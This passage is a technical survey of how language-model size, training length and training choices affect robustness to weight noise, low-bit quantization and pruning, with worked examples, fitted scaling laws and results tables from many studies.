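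The gain from adding noise to the logits also grew with size within Qwen2.5, from 12.5 points in the smallest model to 43.4 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Since that method leaves the weights unchanged, a larger gain from RandOpt in larger models is only weak evidence about their weights.

Dufour and colleagues also found little sign of expertise in the individual copies. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, the best copy gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new questions. Selected copies averaged 69.7% on a set of new questions, compared with 69.4% for copies chosen at random and 67.7% for the original. Noise of this size did no harm on average, and selection added almost nothing. On the chemistry task, where the model must sort reactions into classes, all three Qwen ensembles with noisy weights scored 31.9%, the same as a model that always named the most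 common class.

These results refute the claim that the gains depend on finding expert weights near the original ones, but not the rise in density that Gan and Isola measured. Dufour and colleagues tested no language model above 7 billion parameters, and they say that useful structure may exist around pretrained weights.

Their explanation also works best for weak noise. They argue that a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the logits in proportion to the noise. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by counting how often a proportional shift predicted the new top token in places where noise had changed it. It did so 89.7% of the time at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at σ = 0.004 and 25% at σ = 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at σ = 0.005, where a proportional shift probably can't account for most of what noise does.

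*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* offers another explanation, that a pretrained model already has the ability to do a task and noise helps when it happens to push the model into a state where it uses that ability. If so, random search should succeed more often when the region of such states is wider. Across nine behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the input, random search found an improved noisy copy of the model in 17% of the cases with the widest regions and in none of those with the narrowest. But success did not rise steadily with model size. On GSM8K, the share of the 20 best copies that still gained at least ten points on new questions fell from 0.87 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for Qwen3.6-27B. One likely reason is that stronger models have less room for a ten-point gain, which makes this share a poor measure of robustness.

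### Damage against size in Mamba models

A simpler experiment is to add noise to the weights of models of several sizes and record how much worse their predictions get. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (*HPD*, 2025) did this with two generations of Mamba models, ranging from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention heads. Feng and colleagues wanted to run such models on analog chips, where hardware imperfections act like noise on the weights.

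As the noise level σ increased from 0 to 0.05, the smallest model's perplexity rose by roughly a quarter, from about 36 to about 45. The larger models started lower and deteriorated less. The newer generation, Mamba-2, showed the same pattern. The starting figure of 36 is probably too high, since the same model scored 33.6 under light noise after Feng and colleagues had partly corrected for the noise. A lower starting figure would make the smallest model's deterioration larger.

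They do not specify whether σ is an absolute amount or a fraction of the weights' size. An absolute σ of 0.05 would be ten times the noise in the Qwen2.5 experiment and larger than a typical starting weight (0.036) in a layer 768 units wide. Noise that large would probably do far more damage than this, so σ is more likely a fraction. In either case, weaker noise does not seem to explain the larger models' advantage, because an absolute σ would tend to disturb wider layers more.

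Noise did much more damage in the output projections, the matrices that produce each layer's result, than in other parts of the models. In the 130-million-parameter model, the last few layers were also the most sensitive. Dufour and colleagues also saw the strongest effects from later layers, although in their case the effect was a gain. Feng and colleagues suggest that extra parameters act as a buffer against noise, but they don't test this explanation against others.

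### Longer training makes noise more damaging

Springer and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a simple rule that larger models are more robust to noise. They trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, varying the amount of training at each size. Their main example, the 30-million-parameter model, was trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. They then added Gaussian noise scaled to the starting weights and measured perplexity on the same kind of web text.

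Models became more sensitive to noise as they trained, so training on more tokens improved the noisy models only up to a point and then made them worse. That point came earlier with heavier noise, while with light noise more training still helped over most of the range of token counts.

Springer and colleagues explain this with a network simple enough to analyse on paper. It multiplies two d-by-d weight matrices together, and training adjusts them until the product reproduces a target matrix. The target is made up of features of different strengths, and the network learns the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss. But the feature also gives the noise something to multiply. If the noise on each weight has variance γ², it adds dγ²s through each of the two matrices. The change in the loss of the noisy network is therefore

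2dγ²s − s² = (2dγ² − s)s.

If d = 100 and γ = 0.05, then 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Because the network learns weak features last, each new feature eventually raises the noisy network's loss.

At a fixed γ, the formula's cutoff, 2dγ², rises with the width d, so more features become a liability in a wider network. If γ instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as the starting weights often do, the cutoff stays the same. A two-layer linear network is much simpler than a language model, but in both, the effect of model size depends on how the experimenter scales the noise.

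Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) had much the same effect as noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on six tasks, including mathematics, code and text classification. With a fixed learning rate, the damage to the models' web-text predictions grew with the amount of pretraining. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. Even when they chose the best learning rate for the new task each time, extra pretraining eventually worsened the web-text predictions on four of the six tasks. On two, it also worsened performance on the new task.

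The decline in OLMo-1B after instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) fits this pattern. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't change the weights randomly, so this is weaker evidence about noise than the controlled experiment, but rounding error also tends to do more harm after longer training.

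Differences in training tokens per parameter may therefore confound the size comparisons. The Mamba models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, or about 2,300 per parameter for the smallest model and 214 for the largest. If the Qwen2.5 models also trained on the same data, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had 64 times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion one.

This would account for some of the larger models' robustness if sensitivity follows the number of training tokens per parameter rather than the total number. In that case, smaller models trained on the same data start at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with how many weights they have. If sensitivity follows the total, the comparison is fair. Springer and colleagues' main results can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the total and the ratio rise together when model size is fixed. Training several sizes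 on several amounts of data, and scaling the noise to the weights in each model, would separate them.

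## Rounding weights to fewer bits

Rounding weights to fewer bits is common because it saves memory. A model with 4-bit weights needs about a quarter of the memory of one with 16-bit weights. Researchers have tested the effects of rounding while varying model size and the amount of training data together. At 8 bits, most models lose almost no performance. At 3 or 4 bits, larger models usually lose less than smaller ones, but longer training can cancel this advantage, and some of the damage depends on details of how the model was trained.

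### Sixteen levels and a scale factor

Four bits can represent sixteen values, usually the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The simplest method divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by 7 to get a step size, also called the scale factor. It then stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps. When the model runs, the computer multiplies the stored number by the step size to recover an approximate weight.

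Suppose a group contains the weights 0.042, −0.017, 0.008, −0.031 and 0.070. The largest is 0.070, so the step is 0.01. If the last weight were 0.700 instead, the step would be 0.1.

| Weight | Rounded with step 0.01 | Error | Rounded with step 0.1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 4 steps = 0.04 | −0.002 | 0 | −0.042 |
| −0.017 | −2 steps = −0.02 | −0.003 | 0 | +0.017 |
| 0.008 | 1 step = 0.01 | +0.002 | 0 | −0.008 |
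| −0.031 | −3 steps = −0.03 | +0.001 | 0 | +0.031 |

The largest weight is stored exactly in both cases, but the outlier of 0.700 makes the other four round to zero. Many methods give each group of 128 weights its own step, because an outlier in a smaller group affects fewer other weights. Another remedy is to choose a smaller step and reduce the outlier to the highest level. GPTQ, the method used in most of the studies below, also runs sample text through the model and chooses roundings that keep each layer's output close to the original.

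Because the rounding step scales with the size of the weights, rounding avoids the problem of choosing a fair σ for models of different widths. Von Berg, Datres and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* that, for layers with random Gaussian weights and under certain conditions on the inputs, the relative error of a layer's output approaches a fixed value as the layer gets wider. That value depends only on the step and the number of levels. If real layers behave similarly, any advantage larger models have under rounding must come from training or from how errors pass from layer to layer.

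### The 8-bit failure near 6.7 billion parameters

In 2022, larger models seemed to tolerate rounding worse than small ones. Naive 8-bit inference, which rounds activations as well as weights, worked in small models but failed at around 6.7 billion parameters. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) traced the failure to activation outliers, a few dimensions with values far larger than the rest. These values widen the rounding step, just as the weight of 0.700 did above. In large models, the outliers occurred either in most layers or in none. To rule out a software bug, the researchers tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained in three software frameworks.

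They fixed this by keeping the outlier dimensions at higher precision and rounding everything else. Dettmers (2022) wrote in *llm int8 and emergent features* that this let users easily run OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, two of the largest open models of the time, on a single machine.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues replied in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) that the outliers came from training choices, not from size itself. Rounding did less harm to models trained with stronger weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), a cap on the size of gradients, and little or no dropout (randomly zeroing activations during training). The number format used in training mattered most. Rounding did more harm to models trained in fp16 than to models trained in bf16, which also has 16 bits but covers a wider range of values.

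Ahmadian and colleagues used a favourable training recipe and rounded models of 410 million to 52 billion parameters with minimal loss of performance. Their largest model showed no degradation, whereas OPT-66B degraded by 42% in the earlier tests. This counterexample refutes the idea that large models must break down at 8 bits, but it does not establish which training choice caused the outliers in each older model.

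### Scaling laws for rounding after training

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They then rounded the weights to P bits with GPTQ and measured how much the loss rose. Their law is

degradation = C · (D^γD / N^γN) · e^(−P/γ),

with γD = 0.5068, γN = 0.3439, γ = 0.5907 and C = 0.0598. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by e^(1/0.5907), or about 5.4. The same form also fitted results from two other rounding methods, with slightly different constants.

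The exponents determine when a larger model loses more. Compare a model of 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, with two models of 10 billion parameters:

- If the larger model trains on the same 20 billion tokens, its damage is 10^(−0.3439) = 0.45 times as large.
- If it trains on 200 billion tokens, which keeps the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, its damage is 10^(0.5068 − 0.3439) = 1.46 times as large.

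The two effects balance when the larger model gets about 4.8 times as many tokens. The fit falls between equal exponents, which would mean that sensitivity depends only on tokens per parameter, and a γN of zero, which would mean that it depends only on total tokens. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants are unlikely to carry over to other architectures and datasets, and the factor of 1.46 depends on a fairly small difference between two exponents.

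As with Gaussian noise, training past a certain number of tokens makes the rounded model worse. According to the formula, this turning point comes after only about 2.2 times as many tokens if the model has ten times as many parameters, but after 5.4 times as many if the weights have one extra bit. At 8 bits, it lies far beyond any realistic amount of training data.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar law from larger models. They rounded checkpoints of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, after up to 206 billion tokens of training. Their fit is

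degradation = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967).

The data exponent is almost the same as in the first law, but greater model size protects less against rounding. Under this law, rounding degrades a model with ten times the parameters more than the smaller model if the larger one was trained on over 2.7 times as many tokens.

*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained with rounding on, so their weights can adapt to it. Across 268 runs, with models of 74 to 595 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens, the damage still grew with data, though much more slowly, and still shrank with size. The table shows how the added loss changes under each law when parameters, tokens or both increase tenfold.

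| | Kumar and colleagues, rounding after training | Ouyang and colleagues, rounding after training | Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 4-bit weights in training | Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 4-bit weights and activations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the parameters | × 0.45 | × 0.59 | × 0.44 | × 0.60 |
| 10 times the tokens | × 3.2 | × 3.4 | × 1.4 | × 1.2 |
| 10 times both | × 1.5 | × 2.0 | × 0.63 | × 0.72 |

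When model size and training data grow together, a larger model therefore loses more performance than a smaller one if developers round its weights after training, but less if they round them from the start of training. This comparison is rough because the three groups used different models and data.

Rounding activations as well as weights brings back the outlier problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the difficulty came from the inputs to the second weight matrix of the feed-forward block, where 4 bits could not represent a few very large values. When those inputs were kept at 8 bits, weights and activations contributed about equally to it at 100 tokens per parameter, and the weights contributed more as data increased.

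Researchers are still revising the form of these laws. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) proposes a law with separate terms for errors in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients. An earlier law had 1.6 to 11 times as much squared error when predicting results for larger models and longer training.

### Rounding error jumps when the learning rate decays

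The strongest challenge to the laws for rounding after training concerns the drop in learning rate at the end of a training run. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. Rounding error rose early in training, stayed roughly level for the rest of the constant phase, and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. In the four OLMo2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, the error rose slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then sharply when the learning rate fell steeply over a short period at the end.

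In another controlled experiment, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. At several points, they branched off a copy and lowered its learning rate to zero. All the copies had similar rounding error after the decay, even though they had seen very different amounts of data.

They then repeated part of the work by Kumar and colleagues. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve over the whole run, rounding again did more damage after longer training. With a constant learning rate and a short decay at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter model. The new schedule could also reach a lower loss before rounding, so the added robustness did not come from a worse model.

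These results make the data exponents in the earlier laws hard to interpret, because the exponents combine the effect of more tokens with the effect of the schedule. This problem especially affects the Pythia fit, which uses many checkpoints from each run. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of data, and the pattern persisted when they tried a linear decay in their smallest model. But like their original schedule, a linear decay stretches over the whole run, so longer runs still spend more steps at low learning rates.

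Results from a recent model suggest that the older fits can extrapolate badly. Ouyang and colleagues projected from Pythia that 4-bit rounding would raise the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.4 after 13 trillion training tokens. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (Aizpurua, Singh and Orús, 2026) reports that 4-bit GPTQ raised the perplexity of its instruction-tuned version from 8.87 to 9.30, which is a rise in loss of only about 0.05. The test texts and the details of the rounding differ, but those differences probably can't explain an eightfold gap. The gap also casts doubt on the projection that 4-bit rounding will become a serious problem for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

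The effect of size is better supported, because the laws compare models of different sizes trained on the same amount of data. Developers tend to give larger models a lower peak learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that lower learning rates lead to more rounding error, so this practice should increase it in larger models.

Curvature may explain the jump. In the 160-million-parameter model, the trace of the Hessian stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the decay, much as the rounding error did and as we would expect from the formula ½σ² · Tr(H). Weights trained at lower learning rates moved less when rounded, but the loss curved so sharply around them that the smaller move did more harm.

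Averaging checkpoints can avoid some of this. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights of five recent checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate. Before rounding, the averaged model was worse than the models whose learning rate had decayed, but after rounding to 3 bits, it was better than all of them.

### Tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters

At 3 bits, a large model can lose much less accuracy than a small one. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites results for two instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 models rounded with GPTQ. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 73.7% to 59.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 79.0% to 77.0% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the comparison shows the benefit of adding parameters without adding data.

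Zhou and colleagues ran their own tests on five Qwen3 models, also with GPTQ. The table shows the share of each model's lead over random guessing that remained after rounding, averaged over commonsense, knowledge and reasoning tasks.

| Bits | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
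| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Model size makes a difference only between 8 bits, where rounding does no damage, and 2 bits, where even the largest of these models fails. The failure at 2 bits depends partly on the method, though. In tests by Aizpurua and colleagues, AQLM, which replaces small groups of weights with entries from a learned list, compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits and raised its perplexity only from 8.87 to 11.77.

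At 3 bits, the choice of rounding method can also matter more than model size. Qwen3-14B kept 64.0% of its lead over guessing with simple rounding, while the smaller Qwen3-8B kept 91.2% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

Rounding also lowers accuracy more in smaller models on mathematics tests. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), rounding from 8 to 4 bits lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 73.1% to 72.7%, and that of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 21.3% to 12.8%. *The Quantization Trap* (2026) tested multi-step reasoning in models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Models of up to 7 billion parameters lost accuracy after rounding, while a 14-billion-parameter model kept it. Rounding often failed to save time or energy, and at 72 billion parameters its only benefit was lower memory use.

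Rounding can still make large models less accurate on harder inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) covers five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Rounding to 8 bits largely preserved accuracy, but rounding to 4 bits tended to reduce it more on longer inputs and in languages other than English. The loss varied considerably between models and tasks, so a good average score on short English questions may not reveal it.

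*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest model it tested was the most fragile. GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57.4% of its accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B kept nearly all of theirs at 8 bits. But GPT-OSS-20B used a different rounding format, its rounding may have been tuned only on English text, and its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its weights for each token. The study can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of size.

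### Later layers cancel part of the error

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the Qwen3 models for the source of the size advantage. They compared each rounded model with its original, layer by layer, and described the squared error relative to the signal as

R(next layer) ≈ G · R(this layer) + Q,

where Q is the new error from rounding the layer and G is the factor by which the layer amplifies or shrinks the error it receives. Small differences in G add up. If Q is 1 in each of 30 layers, the final error is about 66 for G = 1.05, 30 for G = 1 and 16 for G = 0.95.

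At 3 bits, the smaller Qwen3 models amplified the rounding error through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. The larger models also tended to introduce less new error. By contrast, Labiosa and colleagues found that the disturbance from input typos built up more in larger Qwen2.5 models. However, a typo changes what the text says, so it may be appropriate for a good model to carry the difference forward.

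Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, found that layers learn to oppose errors. They rounded Qwen3-32B and an untrained copy with random weights to a 4-bit format. The weights of both stayed about equally close to their originals, but the final error in the residual stream was 5.5 times as large in the untrained copy.

In the trained model, the new error from each layer tended to point against the error carried over from earlier layers. Over the whole network, this cancelled 63% of the relative error that the layers would otherwise have added. Almost all of the cancellation came from how layers responded to a disturbed input, rather than from the rounding of their own weights. Removing the cancellation in the middle layers almost tripled the final relative error.

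The remaining error changed the model's most probable next token at about 8 to 13% of positions, depending on the text, but lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points. Chen, Beyer and colleagues saw the same cancellation in Qwen3 models of several sizes and in other families. Cancellation is therefore a plausible cause of the size advantage, but showing that it is the cause would require evidence that it strengthens with model size.

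### Replacing weights with a few shared values

Aizpurua and colleagues used a different kind of rounding to find out which properties of the weights matter. They sorted the weights of each matrix into clusters of similar values, usually 16 to 64 clusters per matrix, and replaced each weight with its cluster's average. This raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B only from 8.64 to 9.08. They then kept each weight in its cluster and changed the shared values.

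In one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, random new values raised perplexity from 9.08 to 9.76 when they scrambled the order of the clusters, but only to 9.17 when they preserved it. In SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, the same changes raised perplexity from 27.5 to 43.9 when they scrambled the order and to 28.4 when they preserved it. Ordinary rounding also preserves order, since it never reverses the order of two weights in a group.

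When many layers changed at once, most of the damage came from drift in the scale of the weights. The researchers replaced the shared values with random ones in the same order, working from the last layer towards the first. Changing two layers raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold, whatever the model's size. They then repeated the test but rescaled and shifted the new values to match the original mean and variance. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed within 1.6 times its starting perplexity until they had changed 56% of its layers. A compressed 3-billion-parameter Llama stayed within twice its starting perplexity for about half of its layers. SmolLM2 reached five times its starting perplexity after a third of its layers and collapsed after two thirds.

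Aizpurua and colleagues suggest that wider layers and a longer residual stream give larger models more capacity to correct errors, but they did not test this. They compared only three models in this experiment, none with more than 8 billion parameters, and the models also differ in origin and training.

The size effect seems reversed in one of their tests, probably because the test enlarged the larger model's weights more. Replacing each shared value in a single layer with its square root (keeping the sign) raised the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter model from 9.08 to about 1,160, but that of SmolLM2 only from 27.5 to 31.5. The larger model's weights were originally much smaller, and square roots enlarge small numbers the most, so the variance of the weights grew 55-fold in the larger model and only about fourfold in SmolLM2. Restoring the original mean and variance brought perplexity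 back to 9.09 and 27.8.

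## Deleting weights: most can go, a few cannot

Pruning goes further than rounding because it sets the chosen weights to zero. Even so, removing half of a large language model's weights often does little damage, and removing the same share usually harms larger models less than smaller ones. But in several models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, deleting between one and six particular weights ruined the model.

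### Choosing what to delete

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, deletes the weights closest to zero. But a weight's effect on the output also depends on the input it multiplies. Take a unit with four weights whose inputs vary independently around zero:

| Weight | Typical size of its input | Typical contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
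| 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 |

To delete half of these weights, magnitude pruning removes the two smallest, 0.10 and 0.02, which causes a typical output error of √(0.20² + 1.00²) = 1.02. Removing the weights with the two smallest contributions (0.50 and 0.10) instead causes an error of only 0.21. Wanda, a widely used method, takes this second approach by multiplying each weight's magnitude by the size of its input and deleting the weights with the lowest scores.

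Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, also adjust the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. They run sample text through the model and collect a layer's inputs in a matrix X. If the other weights adjust in the best possible way, deleting weight m adds a squared output error of

w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm, where H = XXᵀ.

This H measures curvature in the layer's output error, not in the model's loss. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the squared contribution in the table. If the deleted weight's input has a correlation of 0.9 with one other input and none with the rest, adjusting that other input's weight removes 0.9², or 81%, of the squared error.

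A third kind of score estimates how much deleting a weight would increase the model's loss. Substituting this deletion for the noise in the earlier expansion of the loss gives an increase of about ½H_ii·w_i², where H_ii is the loss curvature for that weight. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this score and estimates the curvature from squared gradients that the training algorithm already tracks.

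Pruning can also permanently remove whole units or layers, whereas ablation removes them only for one run. Pruning whole units or layers speeds up a model on ordinary hardware, while setting scattered weights to zero saves little time without special software. But removing a unit deletes its useful weights along with its useless ones.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Redundancy Pruning*, pruned 70% of one layer at a time in Llama-2 models. Deleting single weights chosen by the Wanda method from the most sensitive layer raised perplexity by 0.55 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.31 in the 13-billion-parameter one. Deleting larger structures from the most sensitive layer raised it by about 3,000 and 30,000, respectively. The larger model was therefore more robust to the loss of single weights but, in its most sensitive layer, less robust to the loss of larger structures.

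### The SparseGPT results of 2023

Frantar and Alistarh tested how model size affects pruning. They deleted half the weights in each of nine models from OPT, an open family released by Meta in 2022, and did not retrain them. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the nine.

| Parameters | Original | SparseGPT | Change with SparseGPT | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 | 36.85 | +33% | 193 |
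| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 17.46 | +19% | 17,000 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 11.55 | +6% | 969 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.17 | +10% | 12,000 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 9.32 | −0.2% | 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 8.21 | −2% | 43,000 |

They suggested that large models are easier to prune because they have more parameters than they need, but did not test this. The amount of training data may also have mattered. The OPT models were all trained on roughly the same amount of text, so the largest was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the recommended 20, and may not have needed many of its weights.

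Under magnitude pruning, every model collapsed, and the larger ones generally deteriorated faster. OPT-175B could lose only about 10% of its weights this way before its predictions got much worse. The activation outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found in large models are the likely reason. A small weight that multiplies an outlier, like the weight of 0.02 in the example, has a large effect, but magnitude pruning deletes it early. The choice of pruning method can therefore reverse the apparent effect of size.

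Larger Llama-2 models also tolerate weight deletion better than smaller ones. When Gao and colleagues deleted 70% of the weights with SparseGPT, perplexity rose 5.0-fold at 7 billion parameters, 4.1-fold at 13 billion and 3.0-fold at 70 billion. With Wanda, the increases were 14.7-fold, 9.3-fold and 3.4-fold. All three models were trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion, did worse than all three, with increases of 6.8-fold for SparseGPT and 19.9-fold for Wanda. Longer training may explain part of this gap, since it also makes models more sensitive to noise and rounding, but the two generations differ in other ways too.

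### A pruning law without a term for size

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted a simple formula to ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters:

L = L₀P₀(1 − r)^α.

Here L₀ is the model's original score on a task, L is its score after pruning, and r is the share of the model removed. The exponent α sets how fast the score falls, and P₀ corrects the starting level. Higher scores are better, so L is not a loss.

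According to the fits, a model keeps about 88% of its score after losing half of its weights individually. It keeps 63% if the pruning narrows its layers instead, and 49% if it removes whole layers. The fit for removing layers is poor because the pruning plan changes abruptly as r increases.

Sengupta and colleagues varied model size, but the formula has no term for it. They fitted α and P₀ separately for each model instead. In the OPT family, α was 0.26 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.19 at 6.7 billion and 0.53 at 30 billion. A high exponent does not necessarily mean a fragile model, because P₀ also varies. These are the shares of the original score that the fits predict for the smallest and largest OPT models tested:

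| Share removed | OPT-1.3B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 88% |
| 50% | 58% | 69% |
| 80% | 46% | 42% |

The larger model does better under light pruning, but its performance falls more steeply as more weights are removed. This may be why Sengupta and colleagues describe larger models as better buffered in their results but more sensitive to pruning in their conclusion.

Guessing accounts for some of the steeper fall. Five of the eight tasks are multiple-choice reasoning tests, on which guessing would score about 35% on average. Before pruning, OPT-1.3B scored 53% on these five and OPT-30B scored 64%. If pruning reduced both to guessing, the smaller model would keep 66% of its score and the larger would keep 55%.

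Average scores can also hide the loss of a particular ability. The fits predict that a model with half of it removed keeps 67% of its average score, but 82% of its reasoning score and only 27% of its question-answering score. Part of this difference is again due to guessing, since the question-answering test requires written answers. But a user who needs those answers would find the model far more damaged than its average score suggests.

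### Separate laws for mathematics, code and question answering

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, avoided the problem of guessing by measuring the loss on reference answers. They report losses in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, so a rise of one nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

For mathematics and code, they fitted

increase in loss = A · (s / 0.3)^γ,

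where s is the share of weights deleted and A is the predicted damage at 30%. The exponent γ was 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code, so raising the share from 15% to 30% multiplies the damage by about 13 and 8. No single curve fitted question answering, because deleting weights raised the loss in some cases and lowered it in others.

A depends on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the model's initial loss. Cheng and colleagues could separate these factors better than most researchers because they used Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each at three stages of training.

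In the fitted formula, deleting 30% of the weights raises loss on mathematics by about 0.32 nats more in a model with four times as many parameters, given the same initial loss and training data. But larger models usually start with a lower loss, which the formula associates with less damage. An initial loss 0.14 nats lower would cancel the 0.32-nat difference. It is uncertain how much of the damage is due to each factor, because size and initial loss are closely related. The formula also did not extend well to larger models. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a median curve that ignored size predicted the increase in mathematics loss to within 0.05 nats, while a regression that included size was off by 0.23.

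Cheng and colleagues also pruned public models from several families, using a single magnitude threshold across each model. The table shows how much the loss rose in some of them.

| Model | Mathematics, 30% deleted | Question answering, 30% deleted | Mathematics, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.49 | −0.26 | +4.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | −0.79 | +1.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.06 | −0.45 | +0.67 |
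| Gemma-3-1B | +1.31 | +0.83 | +13.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.68 | +0.54 | +17.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +3.59 | +15.21 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.22 |
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.09 |

With 30% of their weights deleted, larger Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models generally lost less performance than smaller ones, but the largest Gemma-3 model did much worse than the 12-billion-parameter one. Model family mattered more than size. At around 30 billion parameters, Gemma-3 lost about 400 times as much performance on mathematics as OLMo-3.

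The Gemma exception may be due to the pruning method. Jang and colleagues found that a single magnitude threshold deleted nearly all the weights in some attention matrices of a small OPT model, because typical weight sizes differ between parts of the network. In Gemma-3-4B, deleting 70% of the weights by magnitude raised the mathematics loss by 20.6 nats, while Wanda, which also left the token embeddings intact, raised it by only 2.1. Cheng and colleagues did not try Wanda on the 27-billion-parameter model.

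The negative numbers for Qwen3 do not mean that pruning made it better at answering questions. Cheng and colleagues checked four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B whose question-answering loss had fallen, and the models gave no more exactly correct answers than before. By contrast, deleting 30% of Gemma-4-31B's weights raised its loss, by 0.68 nats on mathematics and 2.89 nats on question answering.

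### Deleting up to 99% with retraining

Much higher weight sparsity is possible if the model continues training while it loses weights. Jang and colleagues deleted weights gradually and trained the rest on 524 million tokens of text. They tested models of several sizes to show that the method works widely, without making size their question. Their results still allow a comparison, again in perplexity on Wikipedia text:

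| Model | Original | 70% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 6.64 | 10.04 | 12.72 | 22.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.93 | 9.00 | 13.49 | 16.08 | 23.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.12 | 6.71 | 10.08 | 12.98 | 21.85 |

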